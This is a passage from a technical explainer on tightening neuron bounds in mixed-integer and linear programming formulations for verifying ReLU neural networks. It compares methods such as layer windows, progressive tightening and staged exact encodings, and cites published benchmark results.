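Blin and colleagues, two of whom work at NVIDIA, applied this to 20 neural network verification problems with about 1,000 to 1,900 variables each, solving two linear programs per variable. Gurobi's simplex method, which solved the programs one after another, took 380 seconds per problem on average, and their method took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA B200 graphics processor. They calculate that about 26 processor cores would match the graphics processor if the work divided perfectly among them.

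Blin and colleagues' method reached its limit of 100,000 iterations on every problem, having solved about 94% of the programs by then. An unfinished maximization may have stopped below the true maximum, so the software has to take the bound from the dual problem, where an approximate solution can still give a valid bound. They also widened each bound by a small safety margin.

On average, the programs tightened the range of about 118 of the 1,500 variables in a problem. Gurobi had already simplified the problems and tightened some of the bounds, which probably left less to gain.

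All the programs in the test problem had the same constraints, so a tighter bound on an early neuron could not lower the upper lines used for later ones. The layer-by-layer algorithm would need a separate batch for each layer, with new coefficients each time. For a layer of 256 neurons, the batch would contain 512 programs, enough to use the hardware well if the timings from the test problem carry over.

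Blin and colleagues state that no commercial or academic MILP solver runs this kind of tightening extensively on all variables, because of the computation it takes. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026) describes a solver for piecewise-linear problems that uses batched linear programs on graphics processors for the nodes of the branch-and-bound search itself.

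## What is gained by keeping binary variables in the bounding problems?

A bounding problem that keeps its binary variables models the earlier layers exactly, so its optimum is the neuron's true minimum or maximum pre-activation. In the example network, this proves that neuron C is inactive, which the linear programs could not do. This method, called MILP-based tightening, requires solving two integer programs per neuron instead of two linear ones, and an integer program can take exponential time. Most work on the method therefore focuses on making the programs smaller or stopping them early.

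### The exact bound, case by case

The bounding problem differs from the LP-based one only in that it replaces the triangle relaxation of each unstable neuron in the earlier layers with the four inequalities that use a binary variable z. Stable neurons remain linear.

To bound neuron C, whose pre-activation is h1 + h2 − 2.5, we maximize h1 + h2 over the input square. The signs of a1 and a2 give four cases:

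| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

So h1 + h2 ≤ 2, whereas the linear program gave a bound of 3. C's upper bound is therefore −0.5, and the upper bounds on A, B and D become exact too.

A solver reaches the same result by branching. Splitting on neuron 1 gives a limit of 2 when that neuron is inactive and 3 when it is active. Splitting the active case on neuron 2 then lowers the limit to 2 in both subcases.

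If the solver finishes, any valid earlier l and u give the same result, and tighter ones only help it finish sooner. In the LP-based method, by contrast, looser earlier bounds make the result looser.

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 restricts two neurons together. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes methods that add such joint constraints to the relaxation. These methods also give tighter bounds than the triangles allow, without binary variables.

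### Hard problems and early stops

Badilla and colleagues point out that solving one of these bounding problems is NP-hard. In the last layer, the bounding problem can be the verification problem itself, since verification may require finding the largest amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct one's. Solving hundreds of hard problems to make another easier can still be worthwhile, because the programs for early layers contain few binary variables and the solver can supply a useful bound before it finishes.

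The solver can stop early and still give a valid bound. During a maximization, the relaxation gives an upper limit for each open part of the search. The solver has discarded the other parts because they cannot beat the best solution found so far. The larger of that solution's value and the highest open limit is therefore at least as high as the true maximum. Solvers report this number as the dual bound, and we can use it as u. For a minimization, the same reasoning gives a valid l.

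Suppose the solver stops after the first split in the example. The two open parts have limits of 2 and 3, so the dual bound is 3, which is valid but no better than the linear program's result. The solver may also have found the input (0.6, −0.2), where h1 + h2 = 1.2, but 1.2 is not a valid upper bound because other inputs reach 2. Software that stops a bounding problem early must therefore use the dual bound, not the value of the best solution found.

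Once the solver has solved the root relaxation, its dual bound is at least as tight as the bound from a linear program with the same l and u. Badilla and colleagues fall back on a quick-to-compute formula in the rare cases where the solver returns no dual bound, for instance because it ran out of time.

Shorter time limits give looser constants, as *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes for related programs with quadratic constraints. In that setting, bounding the scores of each test sample separately would take two programs per sample, each about as hard as the original problem. The paper instead proposes solving two programs over a set that contains all the samples, which gives one pair of bounds valid for every sample.

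According to *DCEmbed* (2026), the preprocessing can take substantial time even with a time limit of 0.1 seconds per solve. For a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, the 2,560 programs after the first layer would take up to about four minutes at that limit if solved one after another. Plate and colleagues write that people typically solve the relaxed problem instead to save effort.

### How much tighter than linear programs?

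Keeping binary variables tightens the bounds much more for some networks than for others. Badilla and colleagues computed bounds with both linear and integer programs for 96 networks that classify digits, allowing an hour per bound, and found the two kinds very similar. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, a bound from the linear program was twice as large as the one from the integer program. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, so the binary variables matter more in deep networks.

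All 96 networks were trained with a penalty on the size of the weights, and the team then set very small weights to zero. Both steps may have made the relaxation unusually tight. On Grimstad and Andersson's ten untrained networks, integer programs reduced the average distance between the bounds by about a third, from 1.94 to 1.26.

An average difference also does not show how many neurons become stable, as C does in the example.

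### Which layers to keep exact

A bounding problem has to include the earlier layers in some form, but the later layers are optional. Grimstad and Andersson compare three procedures that all keep binary variables for the earlier layers and differ in what they do with the rest of the network:

| Procedure | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| LR | exact | left out |
| SEMI-RR | exact | relaxed to triangles |
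| NO-R | exact | exact |

LR (layer relaxation) is the procedure used above for neuron C. SEMI-RR (partial ReLU relaxation) also relaxes the ReLUs in the layer of the neuron it bounds, while NO-R relaxes nothing.

Without limits on the network's output, all three give the same bounds if the solver finishes every program. Any values in the earlier layers extend to a full solution, because the later layers can take the values that the network would compute. LR is the best choice in this case because its programs are the smallest.

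The later layers matter when the problem restricts the output. Suppose again that we search the example network for inputs where D's output is at least 0.5, which means that h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The three procedures give neuron 1 different lower bounds:

- LR ignores the constraint and gives −2.
- SEMI-RR relaxes neurons 1 and 2, so it gives −1.5, the same as the first pass of the linear programs.
- NO-R gives the exact bound of −0.5. If neuron 1 is inactive, h2 alone must reach 1.5, so x1 ≥ x2 + 1.5. Then a1 = x1 + x2 is at least 2x2 + 1.5, which is never below −0.5 because x2 ≥ −1.

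NO-R finds in one pass what repeated passes of the linear programs could not reach, since those approached only −0.67.

Grimstad and Andersson also ran these procedures in their test on ten untrained networks, where narrowing the permitted output had barely changed the LP-based bounds. The table shows the average distance between l and u for the widest and narrowest output ranges.

| Procedure | Output in [−1, 1] | Output fixed at 0 |
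|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Linear programs | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| LR | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| SEMI-RR | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| NO-R | 1.26 | 0.95 |

Only NO-R benefited much from the output constraint, with a reduction of 24%. SEMI-RR also includes the constraint, but its relaxed later layers probably have enough slack to produce an output of 0 for almost any values in the earlier layers. NO-R took longer as the permitted output range narrowed, possibly because a tight output constraint makes feasible solutions harder to find. The other procedures' times hardly changed.

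### Why output constraints have a weak effect

Grimstad and Andersson explain the weak backward effect with a calculation on a single weighted sum. Let y be a sum of n inputs xᵢ with positive weights wᵢ, where each xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ. Suppose a constraint lowers the upper limit on y by Δ. One input, xⱼ, can still reach its own upper limit if the other inputs can fall far enough to compensate. Its limit therefore moves only if

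Δ > Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ), where the sum runs over all inputs except xⱼ.

If all the inputs contribute equally, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/n of y's range. With 100 inputs, the constraint has to remove more than 99% of that range before it tightens any input's bounds. In the forward direction, tightening any one input tightens y.

The calculation treats the inputs of the sum as independent, so it understates how much NO-R can tighten the bounds. In the example, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2. If they were independent, requiring h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 would not raise either lower limit. NO-R still raises the lower bound on a1 from −2 to −0.5, because h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs.

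Output constraints had a much larger effect in Grimstad and Andersson's model of an offshore oil field. Two of its networks predict the pressure at the top of a pipeline that carries oil, gas and water up from the seabed, and the model fixes this pressure at a known value. When these networks had five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the average distance between the bounds was 4.12 with linear programs, 2.45 with LR, 2.38 with SEMI-RR and 0.66 with NO-R. NO-R also proved 11% of the neurons inactive, compared with 4% for LR and SEMI-RR.

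Fixing an output is the most favorable kind of constraint because it removes the output's entire range, and the figures average only two networks. NO-R also took far longer than the other procedures, but limiting each of its programs to 60 seconds raised the average distance only from 0.66 to 0.68. This suggests that the dual bounds of the unfinished programs were already close to the exact bounds.

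### A window that moves through the network

Even with the later layers dropped, the programs grow with depth, since the program for a neuron in the sixth layer must include the five layers before it. The rolling-horizon decomposition of Zhao and colleagues drops earlier layers too, so each program covers only a window of consecutive layers.

A window is a pair (s, t). The program bounds one pre-activation in layer t and keeps binary variables for the unstable neurons in layers s + 1 to t − 1. It represents layer s only by the range of each neuron's output and omits all earlier layers. If s is 0, the window begins at the network's input. The window length H is the maximum number of weight matrices in a window, so s = max(0, t − H).

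For a network with four hidden layers, the windows start at these layers:

| Window length | Bounding layer 2 | Bounding layer 3 | Bounding layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 2 | input | layer 1 | layer 2 |
| H = 3 | input | input | layer 1 |
| H = 4 | input | input | input |

The procedure uses interval arithmetic for the first layer and then works through the windows in order:

1. Take the current bounds on every neuron in the window.
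2. Solve a maximization and a minimization for each neuron in layer t, all in parallel.
3. Store the new bounds, which become constants in the following windows.

The bounds are valid because leaving out layers only removes constraints. However, the window loses the dependence among the outputs of layer s, which can now vary independently. For neuron C, a window of length 1 contains only the ranges of h1 and h2 and gives the interval bound of 1.5. A window of length 2 reaches the input and gives the exact bound of −0.5.

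The bounds at the start of a window are its only information about the layers before it, so their tightness matters again, even if the solver finishes every program.

### Results on handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on mnist_fc, the same set of digit problems they used to compare interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN. These problems come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. They used windows of length 2, 3 and 5 for the networks with two, four and six hidden layers, respectively.

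Their formula makes these windows reach back to the input in almost every case. For the networks with two hidden layers, the method is the same as solving full-depth programs. For the deeper networks, it differs only in the last hidden layer, where the window leaves out the first layer of weights. The comparison between windows and full-depth programs is therefore narrow.

The table adds the integer programs to the earlier comparison of propagation methods, using the same 85 problems and 20-minute limit. All columns except "problems settled" show averages.

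| Method | Unstable neurons | Width, u − l | Minimum in the LP relaxation | Problems settled | Bound time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 | 709 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 | 346 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 | 341 |
| Integer programs, full depth | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 121 | 81 |
| Integer programs, windows | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 90 | 65 |

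Integer programs left well under half as many unstable neurons as α-CROWN, and the average bound width was less than a quarter of α-CROWN's. The window method left 5 problems unsettled, compared with 24 for α-CROWN. It took longer to compute the bounds, but its average total time was 155 seconds, compared with 346 for α-CROWN.

The counts of stable and unstable neurons add up to 756 per problem, which suggests they exclude the first hidden layer. With the window method, 654 of these neurons were stable, and 622 of those were inactive.

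The experiment did not include linear programs solved for each neuron, so some of the improvement over α-CROWN could come from optimizing each bound separately, not from the binary variables.

The methods also ran on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues computed the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds on one V100 graphics processor. They ran the integer programs on 512 processor threads, two for each of the 256 neurons in a layer, with a limit of 30 seconds per program. A layer therefore took at most a minute. If all the threads were busy throughout, 90 seconds of bound computation amounts to almost 13 hours on a single thread. A desktop computer with 16 threads could take about 48 minutes to do this, more than twice the time limit for the whole problem.

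Even with this hardware, CROWN and α-CROWN settled more problems under short time limits, because they let the main solve start almost immediately. With longer limits, the integer programs settled more. The window method also settled three problems that had been difficult for leading verifiers. It needed less than five minutes for one of these, number 48, which no complete verifier in the competition had settled.

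Zhao and colleagues used the same problem to test the window length and the time limit. With H = 2, the method proved no neurons stable in the third and fourth hidden layers. With H = 3, it found almost as many stable neurons as full-depth programs did. Making the window one layer too short can therefore eliminate nearly all of the benefit in deeper layers, although we can't tell from a single problem how common this is.

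Removing the 30-second limit made little difference to the number of stable neurons, but bounding the third and fourth layers then took more than four hours. Many bounds improved only marginally after the first 30 seconds. This agrees with the result for the pipeline networks, where a 60-second limit barely loosened the bounds.

### Why a smaller program can give a tighter bound

If the solver finished every program, windows could never give tighter bounds than full-depth programs. A full-depth program contains all the constraints of the window, so its maximum cannot be higher. Under a time limit, however, both methods return dual bounds, and the solver gets further through its search on the smaller window program. The window can therefore give a tighter bound despite having fewer constraints.

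The advantage in the experiment was slight, with 0.3 fewer unstable neurons on average, a width 4% smaller and one more problem settled. The relaxation of the main program was weaker with the window bounds, at −24.8 compared with −0.64. These are averages over 85 problems, so a single problem with a relaxation value about 2,000 lower could account for the whole difference. The windows had a clearer benefit in time, cutting the average total from 202 to 155 seconds.

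Grimstad and Andersson found a larger effect of the same kind. They trained networks with six inputs and hidden layers of 80, 40 and 40 neurons to approximate quadratic functions, and limited each bounding program to one second. With unlimited time, NO-R's bounds would be at least as tight as SEMI-RR's, and SEMI-RR's at least as tight as LR's. With the limit, LR gave the tightest bounds, with an average distance of 7.14, compared with 8.49 for NO-R and 9.59 for SEMI-RR. For the smaller networks with four inputs, the order was still as theory predicts.

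Reducing the number of binary variables can have the same effect as removing layers. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) bounded one output of an image classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, for a single image. Programs with binary variables for only a few well-chosen ReLUs gave tighter bounds than the full program, even when Gurobi had up to 2,000 seconds to solve the full program. This is only one test, but it shows that a solver can stop far from the exact bound.

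### Integer programs in the early layers only

Before the window method, *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented RefineZono, a verifier that uses integer programs in the early layers, where the programs are small, and linear programs in deeper layers. It can also use a fast propagation method alone for the last layers.

RefineZono starts from DeepZ, a propagation method that writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The shared unknowns capture part of the dependence between neurons. After each weighted sum, RefineZono uses a solver to tighten the bounds of selected neurons, then continues the propagation with the new bounds.

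Singh and colleagues illustrate this by verifying that a small network's first output always exceeds its second when its two inputs are between 0 and 1. DeepZ alone proves that the first output is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6, which is not enough. Integer programs for the second layer raise two lower bounds, from 0.5 to 1 and from −1.5 to −1. With these bounds, linear programs for the final layer prove that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, so the first always exceeds the second.

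For digit classifiers with fully connected layers, RefineZono used integer programs in layers 2 to 4 and linear programs in later layers, with a base time limit of one second per program. The next table shows, for four networks with ordinary training, the percentage of correctly classified images that each method proved safe. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN.

| Hidden layers | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono time per image (s) |
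|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 100 | 31 | 47 | 67 | 194 |
| 9 of 100 | 28 | 44 | 59 | 246 |
| 6 of 200 | 13 | 32 | 39 | 567 |
| 9 of 200 | 12 | 30 | 38 | 826 |

The fast methods took less than four seconds per image on these networks. RefineZono proved more images safe than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks tested and the same number on the other four, even though it started from DeepZ's looser bounds. The results combine both kinds of refinement, so they do not show how much the integer programs contributed.

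Liao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that accuracy in the early layers helps later ones. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, they bounded the second layer with either linear programs or integer programs that kept some of the binary variables. The third layer's bounds were much tighter with the integer programs. Liao and colleagues also describe a refined version of the verifier α,β-CROWN that used full integer programs for the first neurons and then ran its own branch and bound, but was too slow for networks with more than about 2,000 ReLUs.

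## How does progressive tightening decide which neurons get more work?

Progressive tightening starts with the fastest bounding method for every neuron and moves to a slower one only while the sign of the neuron's pre-activation is still unknown. Tjeng and colleagues introduced it in their verifier, MIPVerify. They observed that once the bounds prove the sign, tightening them further leaves the neuron's encoding unchanged.

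### The algorithm

The user lists the available bounding methods in order of cost. For each neuron, the software then does the following:

1. Start with l = −∞ and u = ∞.
2. Compute an upper bound with the current method, and keep it as u if it is smaller than the old one. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the neuron is inactive.
3. Compute a lower bound with the same method, and keep it as l if it is larger than the old one. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the neuron is active.
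4. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next method. If no method is left, the neuron gets a binary variable, with the final l and u as its constants.

MIPVerify's experiments used only interval arithmetic and linear programs, but the list can also include integer programs. With all three methods, the algorithm treats the second layer of the example network as follows:

| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Integer programs | Result |
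|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u = −1 | not needed | not needed | inactive |
| B | [−3.5, 0.5] | u = −0.5 | not needed | inactive |
| C | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | u = −0.5 | inactive |
| D | [−1, 3] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] | unstable |

B requires one linear program, while C and D require two each. C also requires one integer program and D requires two. The total is five linear programs and three integer programs, compared with eight integer programs if we used the most compute-intensive method throughout. Both approaches produce the same main program.

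The progressive scheme saves work only on stable neurons. D goes through every method, so it requires two more linear programs than it would have without the scheme. The algorithm also does not rank the unstable neurons. One with bounds [−0.01, 5] is treated the same as one with bounds [−5, 5], although the first neuron's relaxation error is already tiny.

If the upper bound is computed first, each method solves one program for an inactive neuron and two for an active one. This order suits the small MNIST network with certified training, where Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 3,130 inactive and 1,553 active neurons per image. The network of the same size with adversarial training averaged 875 inactive and 3,383 active, so computing the lower bound first would probably have been quicker. Software could also start by tightening whichever interval bound is closer to zero.

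Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding methods between interval arithmetic and linear programs to reduce build time further. In the example, linear bound propagation would prove B inactive without solving its linear program.

A similar algorithm handles the maximum of several values, which occurs in some pooling layers and when a verifier compares label scores. Its threshold is the highest lower bound among the values instead of zero. Suppose three scores have the interval bounds [2, 5], [−1, 1] and [0, 3]. The second score can never be the highest, so the software solves linear programs only for the other two. If these raise the first score's lower bound to 3.5, the software can rule out the third score too.

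### Loose bounds on active neurons

Stopping early leaves some stable neurons with loose bounds. This is harmless for inactive neurons, which always output 0, but loose bounds on active neurons can affect later layers.

Suppose the second layer of the example also contains a neuron E with the pre-activation h1 + h2 + 1. Interval arithmetic gives E the bounds [1, 5], so the algorithm classifies it as active and stops tightening its bounds. E's exact range is [1, 3]. Let a third-layer neuron F have the pre-activation hE − 3.5, where hE is E's output. With E's loose bounds, interval arithmetic gives F an upper bound of 1.5, so F needs more work. With E's exact bounds, the upper bound would have been −0.5, which proves F inactive without further work.

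If linear programs are the slowest method used, this extra work is the only drawback. The linear program for F replaces hE with h1 + h2 + 1 and does not use E's bounds. It gives F an upper bound of 0.5, the same as if we had first tightened E with linear programs. This supports Tjeng and colleagues' claim that the progressive scheme does not weaken the formulation.

The claim is less secure when the list includes integer programs. Solving an integer program would show that hE never exceeds 3, which the triangle relaxation does not imply. Adding this limit to the linear program for F would lower F's upper bound to −0.5, so stopping early on E gives up that improvement.

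The window method of Zhao and colleagues can also lose tightness if a window begins at E's layer, because it then relies on E's loose range. They stop tightening a neuron once it is stable, but the effect in their experiments was probably small, since only about 32 of the 756 neurons they counted per problem were active.

### What the progressive scheme saved in MIPVerify

Tjeng and colleagues tested three features of their verifier by removing one at a time. They verified test images for the small certified MNIST network, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. All columns except the last two show averages per image.

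| Version | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) | Nodes | Median nodes | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounds for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 65 | 0.47 |
| Symmetric constants | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 105 | 3.0 |

Without progressive tightening, the verifier used linear programs from the start, and the build took a little over twice as long. The average number of search nodes stayed exactly the same, as we would expect if both versions produce equally strong programs.

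The saving is modest because the linear programs were quick to solve. About 97% of the network's ReLUs were stable around a given image, so most of each program was purely linear. The network has 1,668 ReLUs after its first layer, and each needed at least one linear program, so the average program took less than five milliseconds. Avoiding a program would save more time on a network where each one takes longer, provided that interval arithmetic can still show that many neurons are stable.

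In the version with bounds for all valid images, the verifier restricted the input to the neighborhood of the test image only after computing the bounds, so it could compute them once, in 3,593 seconds, and reuse them for every image. Even with this one-time computation left out of the table, reusing the bounds saved two seconds of build time per image and added 56 seconds of solve time.

With symmetric constants, build time rose to 4,465 seconds, 97% of the total, even though replacing l and u with −M and M takes almost no computation. Tjeng and colleagues don't explain the increase in their discussion of the test.

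One possible explanation is that the software made the replacement during the build, so stable neurons were treated as unstable. For example, a neuron's bounds would change from [−3, −1] to [−3, 3]. The algorithm would then rarely stop early, and the linear programs for later layers would contain thousands of loose relaxations instead of mostly linear equations.

The times fit this explanation. Even if the software had solved two linear programs for each of the network's 4,804 ReLUs, each program would have taken almost half a second, about a hundred times longer than without progressive tightening. Solving more programs cannot explain the increase, so each program must have become much harder. The one-time build for all valid images, where few neurons are likely to be stable, also took about an hour.

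None of the older verifiers had publicly available code, so Tjeng and colleagues used these tests to estimate how much faster MIPVerify was. They expected it to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three verifiers with symmetric constants. But one of those three, by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, removed the binary variables of neurons whose sign was certain. If the symmetric version of MIPVerify did not, its time of 4,598 seconds overstates the slowdown from symmetric constants alone.

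### Stopping a bounding problem at zero

A solver can also apply the sign test before it finishes a single bounding problem. It can stop a maximization once the dual bound falls to zero, because the neuron is then inactive, and a minimization once the dual bound rises above zero, because the neuron is then active. Zhao and colleagues use both rules in their integer programs.

For neuron B, the relaxation at the root gives an upper bound of −0.5, so the solver can stop without branching down to the exact value of −1.5. For neuron C, the upper bound falls below zero only after the second split, when the search is already finished. For neuron D, the upper bound stays above zero.

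With this rule, when a linear program would have been enough, an integer program takes little more work, because the solver starts by solving the same relaxation. A separate round of linear programs therefore mainly saves the overhead of starting the integer solver.

A solver that tests only for stability can also stop when it finds an input that makes the pre-activation positive, as the compression algorithm LEO does. Stopping then is less suitable when the neuron's bounds will become constants in the main program. For D, the solver could stop at the first positive value it finds, but the upper bound might then stay at 2 instead of falling to 1.

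Most neurons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were inactive, so the rule of stopping at zero applied to most maximizations. But the programs for a layer ran in parallel, so the time for a layer depended on its slowest neurons, which were probably the unstable ones. The rule would then save processor time without shortening the wait by much. Zhao and colleagues used it in every run, including those without a time limit, so their results do not show how much time it saved.

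They also set Gurobi to focus on improving the dual bound, and applied the same threshold to the main solve. Verification only requires knowing whether the minimum is negative, so Gurobi discarded every search node whose lower bound was above zero.

### Choosing methods by layer

Because bounding problems get larger in deeper layers, some verifiers choose the bounding method by layer. MIPVerify always uses interval arithmetic alone for the first layer, and RefineZono uses integer programs only for the early layers.

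Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, instead keep the binary variables close to the neuron they are bounding. Their verifier, LayerABS, escalates in three stages for the property as a whole:

1. It applies the propagation method DeepPoly to the entire network.
2. If this does not prove the property, it uses integer programs with binary variables in only the last few layers, usually two. The earlier layers keep their linear constraints from the first stage. LayerABS works through the network in this way, treating each layer in turn as if it were the last.
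3. If the property is still undecided, it uses binary variables in all layers.

These programs, unlike Zhao and colleagues' windows, keep the earlier layers in linear form, so they retain some of the dependence among the neurons at the start of the exact part.

LayerABS also omits some binary variables from the layer just before the neuron it is bounding. When the solver minimizes a weighted sum, it pushes every output with a positive weight as low as possible, so the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a are enough to make h equal max(0, a). In a maximization, the same holds for outputs with negative weights. Each output therefore needs a binary variable in only one of the neuron's two programs.

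This explains why the linear programs gave exact lower bounds for neurons A to D. Both outputs in h1 + h2 have positive weights, so minimizing the sum needs no binary variables. The second of D's two integer programs was in effect another linear program.

Xu and colleagues compared LayerABS with MIPVerify on six digit-classification networks, using 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. They also ran LayerABS with an ordinary encoding, without the omitted variables. The last three columns show average times, including runs that reached the limit.

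| Layers | Proved in stage 1 (%) | Proved in stage 2 (%) | Reached stage 3 (%) | MIPVerify (s) | LayerABS, ordinary encoding (s) | LayerABS (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 14 | 47 | 34 | 600 | 424 | 396 |
| 5 of 80 | 19 | 51 | 21 | 807 | 491 | 449 |
| 6 of 100 | 32 | 49 | 9 | 925 | 465 | 440 |
| 9 of 100 | 28 | 54 | 10 | 964 | 472 | 459 |
| 10 of 80 | 43 | 45 | 5 | 675 | 300 | 282 |
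| 9 of 200 | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1,199 | 812 | 777 |

Most of the improvement over MIPVerify already appeared with the ordinary encoding, so the stages appear to matter much more than the omitted variables. The two verifiers are separate programs that start from different propagation methods, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues' formulas use one symmetric constant per neuron, so separate constants might make LayerABS even faster.

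The stages have a drawback when the property is false. Only the last stage can return a counterexample, because a solution found earlier may exist only in the relaxation. On the largest network, a quarter of the images timed out in stage 2 and none reached stage 3, so LayerABS found no counterexamples. Marabou, a verifier based on logical constraint solving, found two. Marabou found more counterexamples than LayerABS on five of the six networks, although it proved far fewer images safe.

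A verifier that tightens all bounds repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop. The algorithm in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* starts with DeepPoly bounds and repeats its tightening step until a pass changes no bound or it reaches a user-set limit on passes. It also stops if the bounds contradict each other, since this proves that no counterexample exists.

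### Tightening again during branch and bound

Each split in branch and bound leaves a smaller set of inputs, so a verifier can tighten the bounds again for that part of the search. In the example network, suppose the solver fixes neuron 1 as inactive. Then h1 = 0 and h2 is at most 2, so interval arithmetic gives C an upper bound of −0.5 and D an upper bound of 1. Before the split, proving either bound required solving an integer program. The new bounds are valid only at this search node and those below it.

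*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that combines this with exact encodings added progressively. At each search node, the solver repeats bound propagation until nothing changes and removes the neurons that have become stable. It can then encode a subset of the remaining neurons exactly and leave the others relaxed. Enlarging the subset can only remove solutions from the relaxation, so the solver can add neurons step by step without losing earlier progress.

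Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, measured whether tightening the bounds again helps. A message-passing network takes a graph as input. Each layer updates each vertex's features by summing weighted features from its neighbors and applying a ReLU. They checked whether an attacker could change the network's prediction by adding or removing a limited number of edges, with one limit per vertex and another for the whole graph. Their integer program has binary variables for the edges as well as the ReLUs.

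They compared three ways of computing bounds:

- The basic method uses interval arithmetic and ignores the limits on edge changes.
- Static tightening starts from the actual neighbors of a vertex and allows only the permitted number of changes, choosing those that move the bound furthest.
- Aggressive tightening also repeats this calculation at every search node, taking into account the edges that the solver has already fixed and the changes it has already used up.

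In the paper's small example, the basic method gives a vertex the bounds [−9, 9]. Static tightening narrows them to [−4, 9], and aggressive tightening narrows them to [−1, 4] after the solver has fixed four edges.

Hojny and colleagues extended the open-source solver SCIP to use the new bounds. At each search node, their code recomputes the bounds layer by layer and writes the encoding's inequalities with the new constants. It adds only the inequalities that the current relaxed solution violates, and marks them as valid only in this part of the search. If the new bounds show that a ReLU is stable there, the added inequalities also fix its binary variable.

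The table shows average solve times in seconds for two collections of graphs, using shifted geometric means to limit the influence of a few very slow runs. An instance is robust if no permitted attack succeeds.

| Instances | Number | Basic | Static | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, all | 5,915 | 37.8 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| ENZYMES, robust | 3,549 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| MUTAG, all | 1,589 | 190 | 75 | 82 |
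| MUTAG, robust | 44 | 203 | 101 | 91 |

Static tightening made SCIP about 2 to 2.5 times as fast and took about 0.005 seconds per instance. Repeating the calculation during the search helped little more. It reduced the typical time by about 10% on the robust MUTAG instances, but there were only 44 of these. On ENZYMES, 412 of the robust instances ran at least 10% faster with aggressive tightening, but the typical time did not improve.

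Hojny and colleagues point out that the added inequalities make the linear programs at the search nodes harder to solve. If the instance is not robust, the solver only has to find one successful attack, and the extra inequalities may slow that down. In their tests, bounds from linear programs were tighter than the static ones but gave similar solve times.

Their aggressive tightening responds to fixed edges rather than fixed ReLUs. They expect the approach to work for ordinary networks too, where the solver fixes ReLUs, but these experiments do not test that. For graphs, they recommend running the static and aggressive versions in parallel, since each is clearly faster on some instances.

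## How much time should go into bounds before the main solve?

Time spent on bounds pays off when it shortens the main solves by more than the bounds took to compute. If N solves share the same bounds, the total time is

B + N·S,

where B is the build time and S is the average time of one main solve. Slower bounding methods raise B and usually lower S. For a single solve with small networks, interval arithmetic is often enough, while for hundreds of solves it can be worth spending hours on integer programs.

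### The break-even point

Suppose a fast method has build time B₁ and solve time S₁, and a slower method has a longer build time B₂ and a shorter solve time S₂. The slower method has the lower total when

N > (B₂ − B₁)/(S₁ − S₂).

If the right-hand side is below 1, the slower method takes less total time even for a single solve. If S₂ is at least S₁, the slower method never saves time.

The same formula gives a rule for choosing among several methods. An extra second of build time is worthwhile if it saves more than 1/N seconds per solve. With 100 solves, it must save more than 0.01 seconds on each.

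B and S are wall-clock times here, so the break-even point also depends on the hardware. The bounding problems for one layer can run at the same time on many processors, while a single branch-and-bound search is harder to divide. The user can also limit B in advance by setting a time limit of τ seconds per program. With n neurons to bound and P programs running at once, B is then at most about 2nτ/P seconds.

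Solves can share bounds, even with different objectives, if they use the same network and each solve's input domain lies inside the domain for which the bounds were computed. In the example network, neuron D has exact bounds of −1 and 1 on the input square. If a later query limits x1 to at most 0.5, D's true maximum falls to 0.5, so the old upper bound is still valid but loose. If a query lets both inputs range from −2 to 2, D can reach 3, and neuron C, which the program had removed as inactive, can reach 1.5. Reusing the old bounds would then exclude valid inputs.

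Grimstad and Andersson compute their bounds once, before branching starts, and store them for later solves. Bounds that rely on an output constraint can be reused only in solves that keep that constraint or a stricter one.

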